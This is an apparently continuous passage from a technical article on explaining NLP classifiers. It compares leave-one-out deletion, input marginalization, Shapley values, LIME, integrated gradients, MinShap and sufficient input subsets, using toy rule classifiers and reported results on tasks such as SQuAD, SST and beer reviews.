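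The inputs shrank to an average of 2.3 words for answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), 2.3 for answering questions about an image (VQA), and 1.5 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the network gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

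People did much worse on the tasks with so few words. Their F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the SQuAD questions, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% on the image questions. When Feng and colleagues showed people the reduced text next to an equally short text made by deleting words at random, their preferences were split almost evenly.

Feng and colleagues argue that the networks are overconfident on nonsensical text because they never learned to give it low confidence. To test this, they trained the networks further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average length of the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The increases on the other two tasks were smaller.

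Redundancy alone can produce part of this behaviour. Take the eight-word text "The film was superb, excellent, wonderful and funny", and suppose the prediction stays the same as long as the synonym classifier's output is above 0.5. Seven words have a score of 0, so input reduction deletes six of them, leaving one synonym and "funny". The remaining synonym now has a score of 0.6 instead of 0. "Funny" began with the highest score but now has the lowest, so input reduction deletes it next. The process ends with a single synonym, and which one depends only on how the procedure breaks ties.

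A word's score can also fall suddenly when another word is removed. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, "advertisement" goes from the most important word in a question to the least important after one other word is removed. In Camburu and colleagues' beer review, the score for "good" falls from 0.6 to 0 after "bad" is removed.

In these toy cases, however, the remaining words still make sense to a reader. "Wonderful" is a good reason to call a review favourable, whereas "did" doesn't justify any particular answer about Tesla. The results with human readers therefore support Feng and colleagues' explanation, at least in part, but the shifting scores alone don't, since even a classifier with sensible rules can produce them.

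### Filling the gap with a guess

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical text, so some researchers replace it with plausible alternatives. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) do this with BERT, a masked language model trained to predict missing words from their context. Their method masks one word, uses BERT to estimate the probability of each possible replacement, and runs the classifier on the text with each replacement that is likely enough. It then averages the outputs, weighted by the replacements' probabilities, and compares the average with the original output.

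This causes a different problem, because one of the likely replacements is often the original word. Suppose that BERT gives the original word a probability *q*, the classifier's output on the original text is *f*, and its average output with the other replacements is *g*. The drop in output is then

*f* − (*q* · *f* + (1 − *q*) · *g*) = (1 − *q*) · (*f* − *g*)

The more predictable the word, the smaller the score, however heavily the classifier relies on it. For the "Angeles" classifier from the previous section, with the same nine-in-ten chance of guessing the word after "Los", "Angeles" scores 0.1, whereas deleting it would give a score of 1. The word isn't redundant to the classifier, since nothing else in the text can take its place.

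Replacing the removed word with another doesn't help with synonyms either. As long as "excellent" is still there, the synonym classifier returns the same output whatever word replaces "superb".

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared input marginalization with plain deletion on film reviews (SST), sentence pairs (e-SNLI), and reading-comprehension questions with long passages (MultiRC). For each dataset, they fine-tuned a BERT-based classifier, then measured how well BERT could guess missing words and how much removing words worsened the classifier's performance.

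| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per example | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| How often BERT's top guess is the original word | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| Average probability of that guess when correct | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy lost when one word is deleted (points) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy lost when BERT replaces one word (points) | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy lost when LIME deletes many words (points) | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

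In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gave each of the three words a probability above 0.96. Their importance scores were close to zero, and remained so each of the three times Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights. We can't learn much about a classifier from a score that stays the same after such a drastic change. Across the SST sentences, randomizing the layer flipped the sign of 62% of the scores from input marginalization and 71% of those from deletion.

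The formula guarantees a small score only when the score is a difference in probability, but both groups report log-odds. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98, and the classifier's probability is 0.999 with that word and averages 0.5 with the other replacements, the score is only 0.01 in probability but 2.4 in log-odds. Predictable words can therefore still get sizeable scores when the classifier is almost certain, although the score shrinks as the word becomes more predictable.

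Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization was more accurate than deleting one word at a time. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result but traced it to the test, which replaces the highest-scoring words with BERT's guesses and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. A lower average confidence is better. On the film reviews, input marginalization scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507. When Pham and colleagues changed the test to delete the words instead, deletion scored 0.424 and input marginalization 0.473. The order also reversed on e-SNLI. Each version of the test favoured the method that removes words the same way it does.

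Pham and colleagues then used tests without this bias. In one, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from the film reviews and retrained the classifier, so a larger loss of accuracy meant a better choice of words. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalization. This was the only one of six such comparisons in which the two methods differed significantly. Deletion also agreed better overall with the words people had highlighted, though that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

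### The worry about unnatural text

Gaps were filled because a classifier may behave strangely on texts unlike its training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied this problem by hiding randomly chosen words in several ways and measuring how robust the classifiers' predictions were. Their methods included replacing words with a mask symbol, setting their embeddings to zero, and stopping the network from attending to them.

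They also trained classifiers on texts with hidden words alongside the usual texts, so that such inputs would be familiar. This lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.7 points over six datasets. For 500 short film reviews, they then searched exhaustively for the few words that best preserved each prediction. Ordinary classifiers were on average 0.9 points more confident with those few words than with the full text, while classifiers with the extra training were 2.7 points less confident. The first result resembles the rise in confidence when only "did" was left of the Tesla question, and the second suggests that training can reduce the problem. But the extra training produces a different classifier, so it can't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

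Pham and colleagues reply that deleting a single word reduces accuracy so little that realistic replacements are unnecessary. This is reassuring about averages but weaker evidence about individual scores, since a classifier can react strangely to a missing word and change its confidence a great deal without changing its decision. For methods that delete many words at once, Pham and colleagues' own results support Hase and colleagues. LIME's deletions lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, and replacing the missing words with BERT's guesses improved LIME's scores in the retraining tests.

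None of this affects the rule classifier, whose rules apply equally to whole texts and to fragments. No input is unnatural for it, yet removing one word at a time still gives "good" a score of zero, the same as "movie".

### Leave-one-out as a yardstick

Despite these problems, researchers use leave-one-out scores to judge other explanations. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with these scores in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and You et al. use them as the reference for several newer methods.

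You et al. base their case on implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs at each step. You et al. apply it to the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases.

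This is an advantage over LRP, but every score calculated only from *v* has it, including the Shapley value. In this example, the invariant scores also sum to three times the output.

You et al. compared methods on two sets of film reviews, SST and the longer IMDB reviews, using a classifier built on BERT. They measured the correlation between each method's scores and the leave-one-out scores. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which are both versions of LRP. On IMDB, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

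You et al. also removed words step by step, once from least to most relevant and once from most to least relevant. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two results. Leave-one-out was supposed to be the reference for judging AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but it did worse than both. On SST, its gap was 0.78, slightly below 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, its gap was only 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP.

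Redundancy could explain the wide margin on IMDB. Long reviews have more room to repeat praise or criticism, and leave-one-out can't rank words properly if they all score close to 0. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and You et al. acknowledge that hiding words may also push inputs away from the training data.

For the synonym classifier and the sentence "The film was superb, excellent, wonderful and funny", leave-one-out gives 0.25 to "funny" and 0 to the other seven words. An explanation that gives 0.25 to "funny" and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the three synonyms has a correlation of 0.51 with these scores. An explanation that gives 0.25 to "funny", 0.1 to "the" and 0 to the synonyms has a higher correlation, 0.92, even though the classifier ignores "the".

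## What averaging over many removals reports

Shapley values average a word's added values over every set of other words. For "The film was superb, excellent, wonderful and funny", they are 0.25 for "funny" and 0.2 for each of the three synonyms, which add up to the full output of 0.85.

### The Shapley formula on the rule classifier

For a text with *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets *S* that lack *i*, of [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

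where |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all word orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. One can therefore put the words in a random order, add them one at a time, note how much the output changes when *i* arrives, and average over all orders. The changes within any one order add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), so the Shapley values do too.

In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", six words never change the output. Only the order of "good" and "nice" matters.

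| Order | "good" adds | "nice" adds |
|---|---|---|
| good, nice | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, good | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average for "good" in the eight-word sentence has 128 terms. One of them is the leave-one-out score of 0, which has a weight of 1/8.

"The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" has three relevant words and therefore six orders to consider.

| Order | "good" adds | "nice" adds | "very" adds |
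|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

Camburu and colleagues report the same values, with the last one cut off at 0.116. "Nice" scores about three times as much as "very", although the classifier returns 0.9 because of "very good" and would return 0.9 without "nice". "Nice" scores higher because it raises the classifier's output by 0.7 whenever it is added before "good", as it is in three of the six orders. Those orders supply 2.1 of the 2.2 points in its column. "Very" raises the output only when "good" is already present, and then by only 0.2 or 0.3. The score for "nice" therefore comes almost entirely from texts without "good", where the classifier relies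 on "nice".

Averaging can reveal a word's effect when leave-one-out misses it. In the beer review with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, removing "bad" left the capped output at 1. The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.23, because in many smaller subsets the cap doesn't apply and "bad" lowers the output.

But the average also includes subsets that the classifier handles differently from the full text. Camburu and colleagues apply a classifier that scores only the smell of a beer to "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". It attaches "peculiar" to the smell and returns −0.3. Without "Tastes", it also attaches "horrible" to the smell and returns −1. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", the only word that describes the smell.

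### One word is enough, or both are necessary

For two words *a* and *b*, the Shapley value of *a* is

φₐ = ½ · [*v*(*a*) − *v*(∅)] + ½ · [*v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*b*)]

Suppose the output is 1 with both words and 0 with neither. If either word is enough, *a* adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, these values are reversed. The average is ½ in both cases, and the same holds for *b*. If each word alone gives an output of *x*, then φₐ = ½*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½, whatever *x* is. The two scores are therefore the same whether the words are redundant (*x* = 1), needed together (*x* = 0) or independent evidence (*x* = ½).

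The problem also arises when words differ in strength. For any *v* with *v*(∅) = 0, let its mirror image be *v*\*(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ *S*), which is how far the output falls when we remove the words in *S*. In any order, a word's added value under *v*\* equals its added value under *v* in the reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so *v* and *v*\* always have the same Shapley values.

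For the first sentence, a different classifier could return 0 for "good", 0.1 for "nice" and 0.7 for both. Here "good" adds nothing alone and 0.6 next to "nice", the opposite of what it does in the rule classifier. Averaging still gives "good" 0.3 and "nice" 0.4, so telling the two classifiers apart takes another number, such as an interaction index for the pair.

### More praise, lower scores

In the synonym classifier, each of the *k* synonyms is equally likely to be added first and contribute the 0.6, so each has a Shapley value of 0.6/*k*, while *c* always has 0.25. Each synonym scores 0.3 and ranks above *c* when there are two, but scores 0.2 and ranks below it when there are three. Adding a third synonym to the review therefore moves *c* ("funny") to the top of the list without changing the classifier's output.

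The synonyms' scores still sum to 0.6, so someone who knows which words belong together can add them up. That doesn't work when the synonyms depend on another word. Camburu and colleagues' taste classifier returns 0.6 for "Tastes good, refreshing" because it requires "Tastes" and at least one of the other two words. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". For "Tastes good", both words would get 0.3. Adding a second word of praise lowers the combined score of the praise from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the score of "Tastes" from 0.3 to 0.4. With *k* such words, "Tastes" adds 0.6 unless it comes first in the ordering, so it gets 0.6 · *k*/(*k* + 1), and the combined score of the praise approaches zero as *k* grows.

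### LIME and the choice of altered copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The formula that it fits to the outputs on incomplete copies of a text has one term per word:

output ≈ *b* + the sum of *w*ⱼ over all words *j* that the copy keeps

The scores are the weights *w*ⱼ, which LIME chooses to minimise the squared errors, giving more weight to errors on copies close to the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

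A simple way to make the copies would be to flip a coin for each word to decide whether to remove it. Because the coin flips are independent, a word's fitted weight equals its average added value over all subsets, each counted equally. A synonym adds 0.6 only if the other *k* − 1 synonyms are gone, which happens with probability 1/2^(*k*−1). Each synonym would therefore score 0.6/2^(*k*−1), or 0.15 with three synonyms.

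*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains how LIME removes words from each copy of a text. LIME first draws the number of distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks that many at random. Copies with nearly all or nearly none of their words left are therefore much more common than if a coin flip decided whether to remove each word. LIME makes 5,000 copies by default. Mardaoui and Garreau derive the scores that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows.

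To compare the methods, let *A*(*q*) be a word's average added value when each other word stays with probability *q*. For one of *k* synonyms, *A*(*q*) = 0.6 · (1 − *q*)^(*k*−1). Each method then looks at different values of *q*:

- Leave-one-out uses *q* = 1.
- Coin flips use *q* = ½.
- The Shapley value averages *A*(*q*) evenly over all *q* from 0 to 1. To see why, give every word a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If a word arrives at time *q*, each other word is already there with probability *q*.
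- LIME also averages over all *q*, but for a long text it weights each *q* by *q*(1 − *q*), multiplied by the weight for closeness to the original.

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) arises because the fit estimates a word's effect by comparing copies that have the word with copies that lack it, and there is little to compare when nearly all copies are of one kind. If all copies counted equally, each synonym would score 0.6 · 6/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). LIME's default closeness weights lower this score further because they give more weight to copies with more words left, which are more likely to contain another synonym. The LIME columns below follow from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for long texts.

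| Synonyms | Leave-one-out | Coin flips | LIME, equal weights | LIME, default weights | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The separate word *c* scores 0.25 in every column. Each synonym scores below *c* once there are two synonyms with the default weights, or three with the Shapley value.

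The same comparison explains when a method can distinguish redundant words from words that are needed together. Suppose two words together add 0.6 to the classifier's output. If either is enough, *A*(*q*) is 0.6(1 − *q*), and if both are needed, it is 0.6*q*. A method that treats *q* and 1 − *q* alike, such as coin flips, the Shapley value or LIME with equal weights, must give both cases the same score. LIME's default weights give more weight to high *q*, so each word scores about 0.22 if either is enough and 0.38 if both are needed. This moves LIME part of the way towards leave-one-out, which gives 0 and 0.6.

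A score of 0.22 doesn't reveal redundancy by itself, because an independent word could have the same score. The fitted formula contains more information than the scores, though. With two words and coin flips, the formulas are:

| | Fitted formula | Formula's value with both words | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Both are necessary | −0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

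The word scores are the same in both cases, but the formula overshoots the real output in one and undershoots it in the other. The lime software package returns the constant, the formula's value for the original text, and a measure of how well the formula fits. But in a longer text with several overlaps and phrases, their effects on the constant can cancel out, and the constant can't identify the words involved. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear near the text.

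Still, LIME finds words that leave-one-out scoring misses. Mardaoui and Garreau study a classifier that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, removing any one of them changes nothing, so every leave-one-out score is 0. For a long review, their formulas give LIME scores of about 0.57 for "food" and about 0.20 for each of the other two words. The Shapley values are similar, at 0.67 and 0.17. In 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the scores matched the theory.

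Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the closeness setting, and in one of their examples the score for "came" changes from negative to positive as the setting varies.

KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, fits the same kind of formula as LIME but with different weights. It gives the subsets of size *s* a total weight proportional to 1/(*s*(*n* − *s*)). This cancels the factor *q*(1 − *q*) and leaves the even average that defines the Shapley value.

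#### Repeated words

By default, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, so if "good" appears ten times, LIME removes either all ten or none. For a classifier that only checks whether "superb" occurs, this eliminates the redundancy between two copies of the word. LIME gives "superb" the full 0.6, while Shapley values for separate positions would give each copy 0.3. The redundancy between "superb" and "excellent" remains because they are separate features.

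A drawback of LIME's default is that it gives every occurrence of a word the same score. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the taste classifier uses only the first "amazing". Shapley values for separate positions reflect this, with 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The explanation toolkit ferret switches this default off when it calls LIME, so each position gets its own score, and redundancy between the copies can affect those scores.

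Users can also limit how many words LIME reports. If they ask for six or fewer, the lime package adds words to its formula one at a time and leaves out the rest. A word can then be missing from the explanation because its synonym was added first. Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis leaves out this selection step.

### Integrated gradients

For a reference input *x*′ and an actual input *x*, integrated gradients gives input *i* the score

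(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Let *a* and *b* be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the reference be 0 for both. Along the straight path from the reference to the input with both words present, *a* = *b* = α, where α goes from 0 to 1. A smooth version of "either word is enough" is *f* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Its gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which equals 1 − α along the path and integrates to ½. A smooth version of "both are necessary" is *f* = *ab*. Its gradient with respect to *a* is *b*, which equals α along the path and also integrates to ½. By symmetry, *b* gets ½ in both cases too, so integrated gradients, like the Shapley value, can't distinguish them.

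The two methods don't always agree, because integrated gradients depends on the classifier's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, where a word is only partly present. Let *a* stand for "good" and *b* for "nice". The two functions below match the rule classifier exactly on all four subsets of the first sentence.

| Function | Score for "good" | Score for "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6*a* + 0.7*b* − 0.6*ab* | 0.3 | 0.4 |
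| the larger of 0.6*a* and 0.7*b* | 0 | 0.7 |

In the second function, 0.7*b* is larger than 0.6*a* everywhere on the path, so small changes in *a* never affect the output. Both functions have the same Shapley values, 0.3 and 0.4. The difference between the two explanations comes entirely from inputs that don't correspond to any text, since a review can't contain 40% of the word "good". In a real network, the path runs through word embeddings, and most points on it don't represent any word either.

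### When an ignored word gets credit

If a method replaces words with random ones instead of deleting them, the Shapley values depend on how it draws the replacements. Conditional Shapley values use replacements that are plausible given the words kept, while marginal Shapley values, which many researchers call interventional, use replacements drawn without regard to those words.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between conditional and marginal values with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and this ½ is divided between the inputs. With conditional values, knowing either input reveals the other, so each input adds ½ if it comes first and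 0 if it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, each gets ¼, including the one that the function ignores. With marginal values, the second input never adds anything, so the first gets the whole ½.

The same happens with the "Angeles" classifier. If a method always deletes words, "Angeles" has a Shapley value of 1 and "Los" has 0. If it instead fills the gap after "Los" with "Angeles" nine times out of ten, "Los" contributes 0.9 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for a score of 0.45. "Angeles" contributes 1 when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, for a score of 0.55. "Los" gets almost half of the credit only because it predicts a word that the classifier uses.

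Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Janzing and colleagues think it is. They treat the classifier's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish the words fed into the classifier from the words that happened to occur together in the world. They argue that setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution, regardless of how the features influence each other outside the computer. They note that Sundararajan and Najmi had already found that conditional values can credit unimportant features, though without the causal argument.

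Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP, defined it with conditional values but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are the correct ones to use, and that later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately made it worse.

They also ran experiments with linear functions, using simulated data with 3 and 10 features and smartphone measurements of human activity. They took a feature's weight times its distance from the mean as the correct score. Marginal values came closer to the correct scores than conditional values did, but for linear functions, marginal Shapley values equal those scores by definition, apart from sampling error. The experiments show how far conditional values can differ from a model's weights, but not whether an explanation should report those weights.

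Conditional values may be more useful to someone checking for discrimination. Suppose a program that screens job applications penalises the word "netball" and ignores "she", but applicants described as "she" mention netball far more often than others. Conditional values give "she" some of the blame, while marginal values give it none. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate. It reports that Adler and colleagues welcome credit for indirect influence, while Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical.

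Each choice also has a drawback. Conditional values require a second model of how the features are related, and that model's errors affect the explanation. Marginal values require running the classifier on unnatural combinations, such as "Los" followed by a random word. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which sets features to their values by hand but lets them influence other features. A feature the classifier ignores then gets credit only if it influences one the classifier uses. For text, this would require deciding which words cause which, and it is unclear what that would mean for "Los" and "Angeles".

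Sarpong and Commey distinguish the two main versions of Shapley values by what they measure. Marginal values measure how the prediction would change if someone changed an input, which is useful for debugging. Conditional values measure how the expected prediction changes when one learns an input's value. They recommend that any paper with Shapley values name the version it uses. Readers need this to interpret scores for redundant words, because a score of 0.45 for "Los" could mean that the classifier uses both words, or only that English speakers use them together.

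### Taking the minimum instead of the average

A conditionally redundant word adds something to at least one set of other words. If its added values are never negative, their weighted average, the Shapley value, is therefore positive. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) object to this in *MinShap* when the goal is feature selection. They replace the average with the minimum, so a feature scores above zero only if it adds something to every set.

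Their example is a chain in which *X*₁ influences *X*₂, *X*₂ influences *X*₃, and *X*₃ influences the outcome. Anyone who knows *X*₃ gains nothing from the other two. The Shapley values are all positive (0.33, 0.83 and 1.83), but the minimum added values are 0, 0 and 1, so only *X*₃ passes.

The method assumes null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The minimum is then zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others together, so with exact values MinShap picks out the same features as leave-one-out. Zheng and Raskutti argue that MinShap has an advantage when the added values must be estimated from limited data, because using many sets gives more stable results than using only the largest one.

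The experiments compared MinShap with a leave-one-out method on four simulated problems with 20 numerical features and 3,000 samples, repeating each simulation 100 times. The overlap between the features selected in different repetitions, where 1 means identical selections, was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for the leave-one-out method. MinShap was also more accurate. These results concern features for predicting an outcome across a dataset, and don't show that the minimum is a good score for the words of one text.

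On the toy classifiers, the minimum works only when null monotonicity holds. In the rule classifier's first sentence, the minimum is 0 for "good" and 0.1 for "nice", the same as leave-one-out. In the second sentence, "very" adds nothing on its own but adds 0.2 to "nice" and "good", so the condition fails. "Good" adds nothing to "nice", and "nice" adds nothing to "very good". So the minimum is 0 for all three words, the same as for "movie", even though the classifier returns 0.9.

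## Sufficient subsets, and the dispute over the right answer

In "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the words "very" and "good" are enough by themselves to produce the output of 0.9. Scores for single words can't show this, however accurate they are, so some explanation methods report sets of words.

### Sets that keep the decision and sets that change it

Suppose a review counts as favourable if the classifier's output is at least some threshold τ. A set of words *S* is sufficient if *v*(*S*) ≥ τ, and it is a minimal sufficient subset if no smaller sufficient set lies inside it. A removal set is a set of words whose joint removal takes the output of the full text below τ. It is minimal if no smaller removal set lies inside it. (Some researchers use "minimal" only for the removal sets with the fewest words.)

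| Text | Output | τ | Minimal sufficient subsets | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.7 | 0.5 | {nice}, {good} | {nice, good} |
| | | 0.7 | {nice} | {nice} |
| Second sentence | 0.9 | 0.5 | {nice}, {good} | {nice, good} |
| | | 0.7 | {nice}, {very, good} | {nice, very}, {nice, good} |
| | | 0.9 | {very, good} | {very}, {good} |
| Three synonyms and "funny" | 0.85 | 0.5 | each synonym alone | the three synonyms together |
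| | | 0.85 | "funny" with any one synonym | {funny}; the three synonyms together |

In every row, each removal set shares a word with each sufficient subset. If a removal set missed a sufficient subset, all of that subset's words would stay in the text and the output would still reach τ. Conversely, if a set contains a word from every minimal sufficient subset, removing it leaves no sufficient subset complete, so the output must fall below τ. The complete list of one kind of set is therefore enough to work out the other.

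*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this relationship for classifiers in general, and shows that finding a sufficient subset takes more calls to the program that checks candidate sets than finding a removal set does. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example with a list of three rules, the same form as the rule classifier. For one input, the minimal sufficient subsets of features are {1, 2} and {3}, so the minimal sets that can change the decision are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), it follows that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it appears in some minimal set that can change the decision.

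The sets also sort words by their status for the decision:

- A word in every minimal sufficient subset changes the decision when it alone is removed.
- A word in some of the subsets but not all is conditionally redundant.
- A word in none of them is irrelevant to the decision.

With a threshold of 0.7, "good" is irrelevant to the first sentence, because adding it never raises a set of words from below 0.7 to 0.7 or more. With a threshold of 0.5, it is conditionally redundant.

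The argument about removal sets assumed that adding words to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The toy classifiers meet this condition in these texts, but Camburu and colleagues' beer review doesn't. "Amazing" and "appearance" are sufficient for the full score of 1, but removing only "good", which isn't in that subset, lowers the score to 0.4 because the bad taste then counts against the appearance.

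A stricter definition of sufficiency avoids the problem. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) call a set of features sufficient only if fixing its values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Their example is a classifier that returns 1 if *x*₃ is 1, or if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), the output is 0. Keeping *x*₂ and *x*₃ at 0 guarantees that output, and changing either can make it 1.

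For word removal, the equivalent condition is that the set stays sufficient no matter which of the text's other words are put back. In the beer review, the only minimal set that meets this condition is "amazing", "appearance", "good" and "smell". It stays sufficient when "bad taste" is put back, and removing any one of its four words from the full review lowers the score.

### Finding sufficient subsets one after another

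Checking every subset is impractical for a long text. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, propose a faster procedure called SIS, for "sufficient input subsets". On the first sentence, with a threshold of 0.5, it works like this:

1. Start with all eight words and an output of 0.7. Try removing each word in turn. Without "nice" the output is 0.6, and without any other word it is 0.7.
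2. Remove the word whose loss leaves the output highest. Seven words tie here, so the choice among them is arbitrary, but "nice" stays.
3. Repeat with the remaining words until none are left. "Nice" always goes last, because removing it costs more than removing anything else.
4. Put the words back in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. "Nice" returns first and gives 0.7, so the first subset is {nice}.
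5. Take "nice" out for good. The other seven words give 0.6, which still reaches the threshold, so start again with them. This time "good" goes last, and the second subset is {good}.
6. Take "good" out too. The output is now 0, so stop.

The first round of removals takes 36 runs of the classifier and the second takes 28. With a threshold of 0.7, the procedure stops after finding {nice}, because the other seven words only reach 0.6.

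The removal phase resembles the input reduction of Feng and colleagues, but it continues after the decision changes. Carter and colleagues found that a network's output can dip below the threshold and then rise back above it as more of the input is removed. In one image of a handwritten 9, stopping at the first dip would have left an unnecessarily large set of pixels.

SIS returns two one-word sets when either of two words is enough, and one two-word set when both are necessary. Shapley values can't distinguish these cases. Carter and colleagues show that SIS also makes this distinction for larger groups of words. Suppose there are several functions, each of which depends on its own group of words and reaches the threshold only with the whole group. If the output is the maximum of these functions, SIS returns each group as a separate set. If the output is the minimum, SIS returns one set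 containing the words from all the groups.

SIS guarantees that every set it returns is sufficient, that removing any single word from a set makes that set insufficient, and that removing all the sets from the input changes the decision. It doesn't guarantee that the sets are the smallest possible. It returns nothing for a decision that the classifier would make on a blank input.

### The beer reviews

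Carter and colleagues tested SIS on networks that predict ratings from 0 to 1 for a beer's aroma, appearance and palate. They hid each word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Substituting random words changed the predictions by a similar amount, while deleting words changed them more.

A predicted aroma rating of at least 0.85 counted as strongly positive. One review praises a barleywine's "phenomenal" nose at length, listing vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, caramel and toffee. SIS found three subsets of this review with no word in common, each enough on its own for a strongly positive prediction. Most reviews had only one or two such subsets.

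Carter and colleagues also compared SIS with LIME, integrated gradients and a version of leave-one-out that masks one word at a time. They kept as many of each method's top-ranked words as SIS had used, and with the other methods' words the prediction was often far below the 0.85 threshold. In a second comparison, they added words for every method until the prediction reached the threshold.

| Method | Median share of the review | Largest share |
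|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

SIS has an advantage in both comparisons because it searches for short sufficient sets and the other methods don't. Redundancy can make the other methods fail to find such sets even when their scores are exactly right. For "The film was superb, excellent, wonderful and funny" and a threshold of 0.5, SIS needs only one of the synonyms. "Funny" has the highest leave-one-out score, LIME score and Shapley value, but alone it gives only 0.25. The result shows that a list of scores is a poor guide to which words are sufficient, but it doesn't show whether the scores are faithful.

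The words in the SIS subsets had a median leave-one-out score of only 0.011, although each subset alone was enough for the network to predict a rating of at least 0.85. Redundancy among words of praise would produce such small scores, but so would a network whose output levels off near the top of the scale.

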